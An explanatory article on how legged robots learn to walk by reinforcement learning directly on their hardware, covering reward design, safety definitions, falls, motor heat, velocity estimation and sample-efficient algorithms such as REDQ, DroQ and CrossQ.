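# Safe and efficient exploration when robots learn by reinforcement directly in the real world

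## How a robot learns by trial and error on its own hardware

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A lost board game or a fall in a simulator uses only computing time, but a physical robot has to try actions whose results nobody knows in advance, and some of them make it fall. Researchers who study safe exploration try to limit the damage, and those who study efficient exploration try to make robots learn from few trials.

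Engineers have applied reinforcement learning to walking robots for more than two decades, as Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) recount in *Learning-based legged locomotion: State of the art and future perspectives*. Early systems tuned a few parameters of a hand-written gait. Neural networks later allowed a robot to learn the whole mapping from sensors to motors, but they needed far more data. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes of practice, without a simulator or a ready-made gait. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025), in *Gait in Eight*, needed eight minutes of robot motion, though their best indoor session took 25 minutes including falls and repositioning.

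### One pass through the loop

Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, trained a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. Their set-up is typical of work on such robots. In each 50-millisecond step, the robot senses, acts and records the result.

At each step, the robot uses its sensor readings to form the *state*, which consists of the tilt and velocity of the body, the angle and speed of every joint, the contact of each foot with the ground, and the previous action. A similar list in *A Real-World Quadrupedal Locomotion Benchmark for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has only 44 numbers, 36 of which are joint angles, joint speeds and previous joint targets. The state is an incomplete description, because no sensor measures how slippery the floor is, and the body's velocity is only an estimate.

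The *policy*, a small neural network, takes in the state and outputs an *action* consisting of twelve joint targets, one per motor. Many systems express each target as an offset from a standing pose, so an action of zero means "stand". On the Go1, software then smooths the targets and passes intermediate values down at 500 Hz, 25 for each policy decision.

A *proportional-derivative controller* turns each target into a torque, the twisting force that the motor applies:

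$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^*$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ its measured angle and $\dot{q}$ its measured speed. The proportional term acts like a spring, pulling harder the further the joint is from its target, and the derivative term acts like a damper, resisting motion. The Go1 in *Grow Your Limits* has a position gain $K_p$ of 20 and a derivative gain $K_d$ of 1. Suppose a knee is 0.25 radian (about 14 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 1.5 radians per second. With the gains in SI units, the torque is 20 × 0.25 − 1 × 1.5 = 3.5 newton-metres.

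Each motor on the 12-kilogram robot in *Gait in Eight* delivers 9 newton-metres in normal operation and 18 at its peak. With a position gain of 20, the controller commands 18 newton-metres when the target is 0.9 radian away from a resting joint. A policy that picks targets at random from a joint's full range can therefore push such motors to their limit.

A leg that carries weight never settles exactly on its target, because the spring term produces no torque when the error is zero. To hold 4 newton-metres, the joint has to stay 0.2 radian off. The policy therefore sets torques indirectly, by choosing targets. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) write in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that position targets make exploration easier than direct torque commands do. If the policy picks a random target near the standing pose, the spring term still holds the leg near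 that pose, whereas a random torque doesn't hold the leg in any position. The gains need tuning for each machine. In simulated tests for *A Walk in the Park*, a derivative gain of 1 made the robot unstable and a gain of 20 kept it from reaching its target speed, so the team chose 10.

When the 50 milliseconds are up, the robot reads its sensors again and computes a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. It stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state as one record, and the learning software updates the networks. In *A Walk in the Park*, a laptop completes these updates between one action and the next. The loop repeats until the body tilts more than 30 degrees in roll or pitch, which counts as a fall and ends the episode. The robot then stands back up and the loop starts again.

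### Reward, return and the objective

In *A Walk in the Park*, the robot receives a reward of 1 on every step in which its forward speed $v_x$ is between a target speed $v_t$ and twice that speed. Below the target, the reward is $1 - |v_x - v_t|/(2v_t)$, which reaches zero when the robot moves backwards at the target speed. A penalty of 0.1 times the square of the turning rate discourages spinning.

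Even a formula this short can go wrong. The team first measured forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, and the robot dived onto its head, because a body that pitches over and falls moves fast in the direction its nose points. The team removed this incentive by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane.

A single reward says little about whether an action was a good idea, since a long stride may earn full marks now and cause a fall half a second later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead has the weight $\gamma^t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is its expected return:

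$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over runs of the policy, which vary because both the policy's choices and the physical world involve chance.

*Gait in Eight*, by Bohlinger and colleagues, uses the same speed formula, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 40 steps a second. A reward 2.5 seconds ahead therefore counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a robot that earned 1 on every step forever would have a return of 100. Ignoring the small penalties, a robot that stands still earns 0.5 a step, for a return of 50. A robot that walks at the target speed for one second, then falls and earns nothing more, has a return of 33. A robot that cannot yet balance therefore scores better by standing still, and to learn to walk it has to try movements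 that lower its score at first. One controller in the paper, which had to follow random speeds in every direction, did end up just standing.

### The critic

The return lies in the future, so the robot cannot measure it at the moment of acting. A second network, the *critic*, estimates it. The critic's output $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training compares this estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

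$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward that actually arrived, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Each update moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $y$. If a state just before a fall has a low value, the state before that one comes to have a lower value too, and over many updates the bad news travels back to the stride that caused the trouble. The policy then changes in the direction of actions to which the critic gives high values.

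The critic's training target comes from its own estimates, except for the one measured reward, so its errors can compound. Most versions compute the $Q$ in the target with a slowly changing copy of the network, which makes training more stable.

### Discarding old data or reusing it

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an *on-policy* method, which learns only from data that the current policy, or one very close to it, has produced. PPO runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, often on many simulated robots at once. It then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than average, and makes the better ones more probable. The estimate holds only near the policy that collected the data, so too many updates on the same batch can wreck the policy. PPO therefore removes the incentive to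 move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, away from its old value. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards it and collects a new one.

*Off-policy* methods keep old data and reuse it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every record in a *replay buffer* and draws a random sample from it for each update. Each record contains a state, an action, and the reward and next state that followed. Old records stay valid when the policy changes because the robot's physics determines what follows an action, whichever policy chose it. Only $a'$ in the critic's target depends on the policy, and the algorithm draws it afresh from the current one. Reusing old records does assume that the robot and the ground stay the same, so records from before a motor failure no longer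 show how the robot responds to its actions.

Off-policy methods can need far fewer steps. *A Walk in the Park* used one to train a robot in about 20,000 steps, while an earlier team trained the same model of robot with PPO using 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about four and a half months of experience. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the simulated policy could cross many kinds of terrain and the other robot learned one terrain at a time. Still, nobody could collect a billion steps on one physical robot.

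*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains humanoid walking in simulation with fast versions of off-policy algorithms, so the division between PPO for simulators and SAC for hardware is not strict. That result is hard to reconcile with the view of Frey and colleagues that off-policy methods have yet to prove effective for legged locomotion.

### Where the randomness comes from

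A critic's estimates are based only on actions the robot has tried. If the robot always took the action with the highest current estimate, it might never discover a better gait or find out that an estimate is wrong. Both PPO and SAC therefore use a policy that outputs a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian bell curve for each joint target. The software draws the actual target from this distribution, with a new draw at every step unless a filter smooths the sequence. With a position gain of 20, a standard deviation of 0.1 radian means the torque at each of the twelve joints typically differs by 2 newton-metres from the policy's average choice.

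Left to itself, training tends to narrow these curves around whatever has worked so far. SAC counteracts this by adding the policy's *entropy* $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how spread out its choices are, to the reward:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\right]$$

The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and SAC can adjust it automatically during training. PPO offers a similar bonus for randomness as an option. Some systems also start with purely random actions. In *A Walk in the Park*, the robot draws its actions uniformly from the allowed range for the first 1,000 steps, or about a minute. After training, the software can switch off the noise and use the policy's average action, as Bohlinger and colleagues do when they measure walking speed.

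The entropy term depends only on the spread of the robot's actions, so a harmless wobble of the hip counts as much as a kick that throws the robot over if the spread is equal. Only the reward distinguishes the two, and only after the critic has been trained on data from falls.

### From scratch, fine-tuning and adaptation

Frey and colleagues report that engineers now train most low-level locomotion controllers mainly in simulation, predominantly with PPO, and then transfer them to the robot. Researchers disagree about how far training on the physical robot can add to or replace this. A robot can learn on its own hardware in three settings. It can train from scratch, as in *A Walk in the Park*; fine-tune a policy from a simulator, as in *SLowRL* (2026), which does this for jumping and trotting on a Unitree Go2; or adapt after a change in its body or surroundings. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*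 (2026), a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms must cope with a 15-kilogram load or an oily floor. About 30 minutes of data from the physical robot go into a learned dynamics model, in which the policy trains further.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on all three settings describe their methods as safe, but their safety claims differ greatly in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts these claims by how firmly a method enforces its constraints.

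The weakest safety claim is that the robot fails less often than it would with another method. Researchers support it by counting failures. Bohlinger and colleagues recorded 15 falls while their robot learned to walk in an office with their preferred algorithm, and 43 with a version of SAC. The SAC runs also used a different filter and half the control rate, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap. A lower count also does not guarantee fewer falls with another robot or on another floor. *Grow Your Limits* reports fewer falls with its method, but acknowledges that its main goal is efficient learning and that it does not try to ensure safety formally.

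A stronger claim limits the *expected cost* of failure. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to unwanted events and requires that the expected total stay within a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

A constrained decision process, the standard framework for learning under safety limits, caps the average cost per episode. If each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.1 per episode, the robot may fall once in ten episodes on average. It may still fall several times in a row if enough episodes without falls balance them. An algorithm may also exceed the budget many times during training and meet it only at the end.

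A *guarantee with a stated probability* means that a constraint holds with probability at least $p$, given certain assumptions. The probability can apply to each step or to all of training. If each step has a 99.9% chance of meeting the constraint and the steps are independent, the chance of no violation in 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 Hz, is only 37%. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for all of training, which is better suited to learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance, the method keeps to the cost budget in every training episode. The budget limits expected cost, so the theorem does not rule out an individual fall. It also assumes that the robot starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, that its dynamics are smooth within known bounds, and that its dynamics model gives reliable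 estimates of its own error.

How strict a robot's safety constraints need to be depends on how much harm one failure would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a car crash, and softer ones where the system can recover. A small robot that tips over on foam mats can recover, so softer constraints suit it. For the most agile walking, engineers currently have little choice but to use softer constraints because, as Frey and colleagues point out, legged robots can already do much more than anyone can formally certify as safe.

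## What falls, wear and unstable training cost on a physical robot

Falls are only part of the difficulty of training a physical robot. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. Five apply directly to a walking robot: it has to learn from few samples, respect safety constraints, act on incomplete information, compute every action in time, and cope with delays in its sensors and motors. The other four are handling large numbers of sensors and actions, working with reward functions that are vague or combine several aims, learning from old logs, and explaining decisions to the system's operators.

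Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described similar obstacles from their work with robot arms and a small four-legged robot called Minitaur. They reported that SAC needed two hours of robot data to learn to walk, while a method that planned with a learned dynamics model needed five minutes. The SAC-based algorithm in *Gait in Eight* now needs eight minutes. For simple walking, then, much of the remaining burden of a session comes from something other than the robot's motion.

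### Time lost to falls

In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith and colleagues estimate that a fall costs 5 to 10 seconds, in which a robot running at 20 Hz could have recorded 100 to 200 steps. A session of $N$ steps at $f$ steps a second, with $n$ falls that take $t_{\text{fall}}$ seconds each, therefore lasts about

$$T = \frac{N}{f} + n\,t_{\text{fall}}$$

The 80,000-step runs by Smith and colleagues contain about 67 minutes of motion. Four hundred falls at 7.5 seconds each would add 50 minutes, enough to record another 60,000 steps. The robot in *A Walk in the Park* needed a third as many to learn to walk. The real number of falls was probably lower, since the researchers put a whole run at roughly 80 minutes, which leaves time for about 100.

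Problems other than falls also interrupt training. Bohlinger and colleagues recorded five sessions in which their robot learned to walk forward over 20,000 steps. Four sessions used CrossQ, a faster algorithm related to SAC. The policy set joint targets directly in some sessions and in others adjusted the foot positions of a *central pattern generator*, a program that makes the robot trot on the spot.

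| Place | Method | Recorded falls | Pure motion | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | SAC, joint targets | 43 | 17 min | 40 min |
| Office | CrossQ, joint targets | 15 | 8 min | 25 min |
| Office | CrossQ, pattern generator | 38 | 8 min | 30 min |
| Outdoors | CrossQ, joint targets | 19 | 8 min | 19 min |
| Outdoors | CrossQ, pattern generator | 39 | 8 min | 17 min |

With the pattern generator, the robot fell almost the same number of times in both places, but the office session took 13 minutes longer. In the master's thesis on these experiments, *On-robot Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Kinzel (2024) attributes the extra time to the cramped office, where someone often had to carry the robot back to its starting place.

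The falls recorded in the thesis also vary widely in severity. Most of the pattern generator's 38 office "falls" were safety stops, which ended the episode before the robot tipped over, and training could then resume without anyone touching the robot. A fall count can therefore make a controller that triggers safety stops look worse than one that lets the robot hit the floor.

### Floor space and supervision

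Lack of floor space wastes more training time as a robot gets faster. On a 5-metre lane, a robot that walks at 0.1 metres per second can record 1,000 steps at 20 Hz before it reaches the end. At 0.62 metres per second, the top average speed in *Grow Your Limits*, it reaches the end in 8 seconds, after about 160 steps. If carrying the robot back then takes 7.5 seconds, that takes up nearly half the session. Smith and colleagues suspect that lack of space limited their robot's final speed.

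The 5-metre lane comes from an early experiment with SAC that Ibarz and colleagues describe. People carried the robot back every time it reached the end. In another project, they returned a hockey puck to a robot arm after each shot. Both projects stopped when the researchers' backs began to hurt, after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials.

A different task can remove the carrying. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a 1.2-kilogram robot with four legs and eight motors that learns to walk in about an hour. At each step it receives the reward

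$$r_t = (p_t - p_{t-1})\cdot u_t$$

where $p_t$ is its position on the floor and $u_t$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction it should go. When the robot leaves a circle marked out in software, the arrow flips to point back towards the centre. The robot walks back and forth without a physical reset, and since the reward counts only progress, it needs no separate rule for the edge of the area.

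Robots learning in the real world usually still need someone to watch them. Ibarz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most robot-learning experiments had paired one robot with one human operator, who reset the scene and stopped the robot when it became unsafe. They ran seven grasping arms day and night under a single operator. Such arms pick objects out of a bin, so a simple scripted movement can prepare the next trial. But the ceiling lights turned off automatically for part of the night, which left the camera images very dark. A walking robot can also leave its workspace. In *SLIM* (2025), researchers used a leash on a four-legged robot with a mounted arm until its simulator-trained policy became more reliable.

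Tuning a learning algorithm on a physical robot also takes many hours of supervision. If a team compares ten settings and runs each three times to average out luck, at 25 minutes a session, somebody has to attend the robot for twelve and a half hours. The same comparison needs no attendant in a simulator, which is why Bohlinger and colleagues compared algorithms there first, with ten runs of each.

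### Torque spikes, worn gears and repairs

Random exploration strains a motor when the joint target jumps. With a position gain of 20, a target that jumps by 0.5 radian between two steps changes the commanded torque by 10 newton-metres unless a filter smooths the jump. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the jerky motion from such noise can damage gearboxes and motors. To measure jerkiness, Bohlinger and colleagues add up the squared changes in the actions over all joints:

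$$\sum_{j}\left(a_t^{\,j} - a_{t-1}^{\,j}\right)^2$$

The score sums the squares of the joint movements, so one joint that jumps by 0.5 radian scores 0.25, while twelve joints that each move by 0.1 radian score only 0.12 in total. In simulation, CrossQ had the lowest score and the fewest falls of the algorithms compared. The score is easy to compute but is only a proxy for wear, since it leaves out the load on the leg and the shock of landing.

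Direct figures for wear are rarer. Ibarz and colleagues found that damage to a gripper's fingers lowered one arm's grasping performance by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. They also report that, in extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks because the robot's dynamics had changed. Such changes also make older data in the replay buffer less accurate.

The damage from a fall is harder to quantify than the time it takes. Smith and colleagues call the damage nontrivial but give a figure only for the time. Kinzel thanks a colleague for his skill in repairing the robot. Two of Kinzel's controllers were left out of the hardware tests because they were too likely to break it. One set joint targets without a filter and had been the fastest in simulation, at 2.2 metres per second against 1.3 for the best filtered version. The other, a variant of the pattern generator, had caused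 more than 100 terminations in its first 10,000 steps, which at 40 Hz is more than one every two and a half seconds.

Some teams design the hardware or the training schedule to make breakage easier to repair or less frequent. Lupu and colleagues 3D-print the Ant's legs and body so that a laboratory can replace a single part. The components cost about $2,200. A version with plastic-geared motors costs about $500, but its motors wear and overheat more easily. *SLIM* reports that getting the arm to work by itself on a table before training the arm and legs together greatly reduced damage to the arm's gears.

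### Heat and battery

Most of the heat in a leg motor comes from its electrical resistance and grows with the square of the torque, so holding twice the torque produces four times the heat. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Unitree Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot walked at 1 metre per second for about two hours before it overheated, with charge left in the battery. With a learned policy and a 5-kilogram load, it lasted 19 minutes, which is shorter than many training sessions.

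A learned gait can run cooler than the manufacturer's controller. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a version of the same robot with wheels on its legs. The manufacturer's controller overheated after 34 minutes at 1 metre per second, while the hottest motor under a learned policy levelled off at around 60 °C. The heat depends on the load and on how the gait distributes the work among the joints.

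A policy learns very little from an ordinary temperature penalty, because motors take tens of minutes to warm up. In the model of Ségas and colleagues, an extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds and eventually by roughly 20 degrees. With a discount factor of 0.99 at 20 Hz, a penalty 20 seconds ahead counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. The learning algorithm therefore gets almost no signal linking the heat to the stride that caused it.

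Ségas and colleagues therefore penalise a prediction. From the squared torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second, a thermal model calculates the temperature that each motor would reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. The software rescales each prediction to a number $x_i$, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, and combines the twelve numbers into one penalty:

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

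The high exponent makes the hottest motor dominate the penalty. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88, whereas a plain average would be 0.08. The team trained a policy with this penalty in simulation. Using that policy, the physical robot walked with the same 5 kilograms for 174 minutes, until the battery ran down. Fitting the thermal model took two recordings of more than four hours each, so the method suits a robot that will walk for many hours better than one that will train for twenty minutes.

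Motor heat and battery charge also change how the robot moves long before it shuts down. *SLIM* warns that a very hot motor on the Unitree Go1 makes walking unpredictable and dangerous, and Kinzel notes that the battery level affects how the motors respond. Lupu and colleagues power their Ant from a wall socket, which avoids the battery but requires a cable.

### Measuring the reward

A simulator provides the robot's exact speed, but a physical robot has to estimate it. If the reward is based on walking at a target speed, every error in the estimate becomes an error in the reward.

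One method estimates velocity by subtracting gravity from the accelerometer's measurements and adding up the acceleration that remains. Subtracting gravity correctly requires an accurate estimate of the body's tilt. If that estimate is off by one degree, about 0.17 metres per second squared of gravity is counted as acceleration in the forward direction, and after three seconds the speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second. Kinzel found that these velocity estimates were reliable just after calibration and then drifted. The only correction was to halt the robot and recalibrate.

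*Leg odometry* estimates the body's speed from the joint angles. A foot planted on the ground moves backwards relative to the body as fast as the body moves forward. Feet in the air swing the other way, so the software has to detect which feet are standing. The robot in *Gait in Eight* has no foot sensors, and its software treats all four feet as always on the ground. Suppose it trots at 0.5 metres per second, with two feet standing and two swinging forward at the same speed relative to the body. The standing feet imply a speed of +0.5 and the swinging feet imply −0.5, so the average is zero.

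Bohlinger and colleagues combined the two methods with a *Kalman filter*, which weights each measurement by how reliable it is. Leg odometry stopped the estimate from drifting far but made it consistently too low. Kinzel reports that the robot's target was 0.25 metres per second, but it learned to walk at 0.65, with bursts of 0.85 over about a metre. Under the reward formula, a correct reading of 0.65 would have earned 0.2 a step before penalties, while a reading between 0.25 and 0.5 earns the full 1. Because the estimate was too low, the robot kept being rewarded for walking faster. The total reward also became a poor guide to progress because it depended mostly on how long the robot stayed up, so Kinzel had to judge the gaits from video.

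A constant error in the reward would do little harm to learning, because it adds the same amount to every action's value as long as the episode continues. An error that varies with the gait is worse, because the policy can raise its reward by moving in ways that inflate the estimate.

Smith and colleagues estimated the robot's speed with an Intel RealSense T265, a tracking camera on its neck that infers motion from images. They found it more reliable and less prone to drift than the Kalman filters used in earlier work, but they give no error figures. Because the camera moves with the robot, they could also use it outdoors on grass. Lupu and colleagues used an overhead webcam that tracks printed markers on the robot and measures its position directly, but only within the camera's view. A motion-capture system can be even more accurate, but Bohlinger and colleagues rejected it because it restricts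 training to a laboratory.

### Delay and computing time

By the time a motor carries out an action, the robot is no longer in the state the policy observed. With a 40-millisecond delay, a joint swinging at 5 radians per second has moved 0.2 radians, enough to change the torque by 4 newton-metres at a position gain of 20. Ibarz and colleagues found that SAC learned efficiently on a simulated walking robot without delay but failed when they increased the delay. To address this, they gave the policy a short history of observations and actions, from which it can infer what is already under way.

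*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of delays in four simulated tasks, including walking on two and four legs. Two algorithms performed worse as the delay in actions or observations rose towards 20 steps. Delayed rewards did less harm, and in most tasks performance dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. An algorithm can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, but late observations make the robot act on outdated information.

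Learning adds its own load on the computer. If the software has to finish all its updates between two actions, then

$$\text{replay ratio} \times t_{\text{update}} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

At 20 Hz and a replay ratio of 20, each update must finish within 2.5 milliseconds, so earlier teams used laptops with dedicated graphics processors. With a replay ratio of 1, CrossQ let Bohlinger and colleagues use an ordinary MacBook and double the control rate to 40 Hz. The robot could then correct its balance twice as often and collect its 20,000 steps in half the time.

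### When an update makes the policy worse

In simulation, a bad update only causes a dip in a learning curve, but on a robot the new policy moves the motors at the next step. At 20 Hz with a replay ratio of 20, the software updates the networks 400 times a second, so nobody can inspect a policy before the robot carries it out. If an error in the critic makes a violent kick look valuable, the robot may have to kick, and perhaps fall, before new data can correct the error.

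Such errors are common enough to plan for. Ibarz and colleagues report that results often vary greatly between runs of the same algorithm, and that they can vary more with off-policy methods than with on-policy ones. An average learning curve can also hide bad episodes that occur after an algorithm has converged. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed measuring the percentage of these later episodes whose return is below the normal range of the best final policy. At 5%, one episode in twenty goes clearly worse than it should, and on hardware that episode may end in a fall.

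A robot can also learn bad behaviour. Under the SAC policy in *Gait in Eight*, the robot jumped heavily on its front legs and hardly moved forward. Outdoors, a CrossQ policy first learned to throw the robot backwards to avoid tipping forwards.

In *Grow Your Limits*, the robot's speed dips halfway through training, at 40,000 steps, when the software resets the networks to restore their plasticity. Smith and colleagues also tried training the robot with its full range of joint targets and no penalty on large ones. In simulation, a policy trained this way eventually walked well after many falls. On the physical robot, the movements were so aggressive that the team could not collect even a small amount of data.

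## Learning from little data without losing the ability to learn

An extra step on a robot takes 50 milliseconds of motion and may end in a fall, whereas an extra learning update takes only computing time. Raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, is therefore an obvious way to make a robot learn from fewer steps. Standard SAC makes one update per step, so its critic may learn much less than it could from the recorded data. At a replay ratio of 20, a session of 20,000 steps yields 400,000 updates instead of 20,000.

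Raising the number of updates per step without changing anything else does not work well. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran SAC with 20 updates per step, and it performed poorly on their hardest simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid. Researchers have offered two main explanations: errors build up in the critic, and the networks fit early data so closely that they stop learning from later data.

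### Where the error enters the critic's target

SAC trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their estimates. With the entropy bonus included, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

The bar marks each critic's *target network*, a slowly changing copy of that critic. The robot has measured the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. But $a'$ comes from the current policy, and the robot may never have tried it in $s'$, so $\bar{Q}_i(s',a')$ may be little more than a guess. Training also moves the policy towards actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake.

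Suppose two actions are both worth 50, and a single critic is equally likely to put each of them 5 too high or 5 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 55 three times out of four and averages 52.5, which is 2.5 too high. This excess enters the target for the preceding state, and then the target for the state before that. If every target gains an error $e$, the estimates end up wrong by $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ with a discount factor of 0.99. For a robot with a maximum return of 100, an excess of 0.1 per target grows to 10.

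With a replay ratio of 20, the software makes 20 updates before the next record can correct such an error, and each update can spread the error further.

An error of the same size for every action would do no harm, because it would not change the ranking of the actions. Chen and colleagues therefore measured both the error's average and its variation between actions. With SAC at 20 updates per step, the average error fluctuated during training and the variation was large.

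### Ten critics, or two critics with dropout

REDQ, the remedy Chen and colleagues proposed, trains ten critics that start from different random weights. For each update, the software picks two at random, builds the target from the lower of their estimates, and trains all ten towards it. The policy moves towards actions with a high average estimate across all ten critics.

In the example above, taking the lower of two independent estimates for each action, and then choosing the better action, gives an average of 49.4, which is slightly too low instead of 2.5 too high. For a simplified version of the algorithm with a finite list of actions, the paper proves that taking the minimum over more critics lowers the expected error. Adding critics to the ensemble without including them in the minimum leaves the expected error unchanged but makes the average steadier.

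SAC already takes the lower of two estimates, so the minimum alone cannot explain REDQ's success. A version that averaged the whole ensemble without a minimum did better than SAC at the same replay ratio, but worse than REDQ. REDQ, which uses both an ensemble and a minimum, learned much faster than standard SAC. It also matched or beat a leading method that adds artificial data from a learned dynamics model.

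Training ten critics takes a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with two critics that use *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it runs. One network then gives slightly different estimates from run to run, much as the members of an ensemble do. The critics also use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard average and spread, and makes dropout more effective.

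DroQ needed about as little data as REDQ to learn on four simulated bodies, and it computed faster. Twenty updates took about 0.95 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for REDQ. Both times are far too long for a robot that acts every 50 milliseconds, but Hiraoka and colleagues ran the test on an old graphics card. A year later, *A Walk in the Park* used DroQ on a physical robot, with 20 updates between actions.

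### Networks that stop learning from new data

A high replay ratio also exposes the networks to early records far more often than to late ones, because early records spend longer in the replay buffer. If each update draws $B$ records at random and the replay ratio is $G$, then by step $T$ the software has used a record from step $t$ about

$$G\,B\,\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

times. With 20 updates per step, 256 records per update and a session of 20,000 steps, it uses a record from step 1,000 about 15,000 times and one from step 19,000 about 260 times. The early records mostly show a robot that moves at random and falls.

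In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed how much damage overtraining on early data can do. They let SAC collect 100 records on a simulated four-legged running task, made 100,000 updates on those records alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the policy had not recovered. No one would train a robot this way, but the researchers saw a similar failure with only nine updates per step.

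Nikishin and colleagues took the replay buffer from a failed training run with nine updates per step and gave it to freshly initialised networks, which quickly learned to run well. The data had therefore been good enough, but the old networks had lost the ability to learn from it. The researchers call this tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*.

Their remedy is to reset the networks periodically. In the SAC experiments, they reinitialise all the networks every 200,000 steps but keep the replay buffer. Performance collapses at each reset but typically recovers within a few thousand steps, because the new networks can train on everything recorded so far. Emptying the buffer as well made the results much worse. With each version at its best settings, resets raised SAC's typical score across a set of simulated tasks from 501 to 656 out of 1,000. The benefit grew with the replay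 ratio, and at 32 updates per step resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

These intervals are hard to carry over to a robot. At 20 Hz, 200,000 steps take almost three hours, which is longer than most training sessions, so a robot's networks have to be reset much earlier, as *Grow Your Limits* does at 40,000 steps. If recovery took 3,000 steps, the robot would move clumsily for two and a half minutes and probably fall. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new networks on the stored data before they act, or blending the old and new policies for a while. Either would suit a robot better than switching abruptly to the new policy.

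### CrossQ: one update per step

If most of the trouble comes from making many updates per step, a team could try to learn more from each update. *CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) did this by changing the critic's network. It makes one update per step, as standard SAC does, but on most simulated tasks it needed no more steps than REDQ and DroQ to learn.

The main change is *batch normalisation*. For each unit in the network, it subtracts the average value over the current batch of records and divides by the spread:

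$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

Batch normalization makes training faster in many other uses of neural networks, but earlier attempts to use it in critics had failed. The critic has to evaluate both $(s,a)$, which comes from the replay buffer and may contain an action from an early, poorly trained policy, and $(s',a')$, which contains an action from the current policy. The average and spread it calculates from the old actions do not fit the new ones, so the critic's estimates for the new actions become unreliable.

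CrossQ puts the pairs $(s,a)$ and $(s',a')$ into one batch and runs it through the critic, so that both sets share an average and spread. The same run produces $Q(s,a)$ and the $Q(s',a')$ in the target, and the algorithm no longer needs a target network. A target network makes training more stable, but its estimates lag behind the critic's, which delays new information. CrossQ also widens each layer of the critic from 256 units to 2,048, which helps somewhat.

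The changes depend on each other. Training failed completely on half the tasks when Bhatt and colleagues added batch normalisation but kept the target networks, and it diverged when they used neither. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) studies how best to calculate the averages in each network and supports CrossQ's method.

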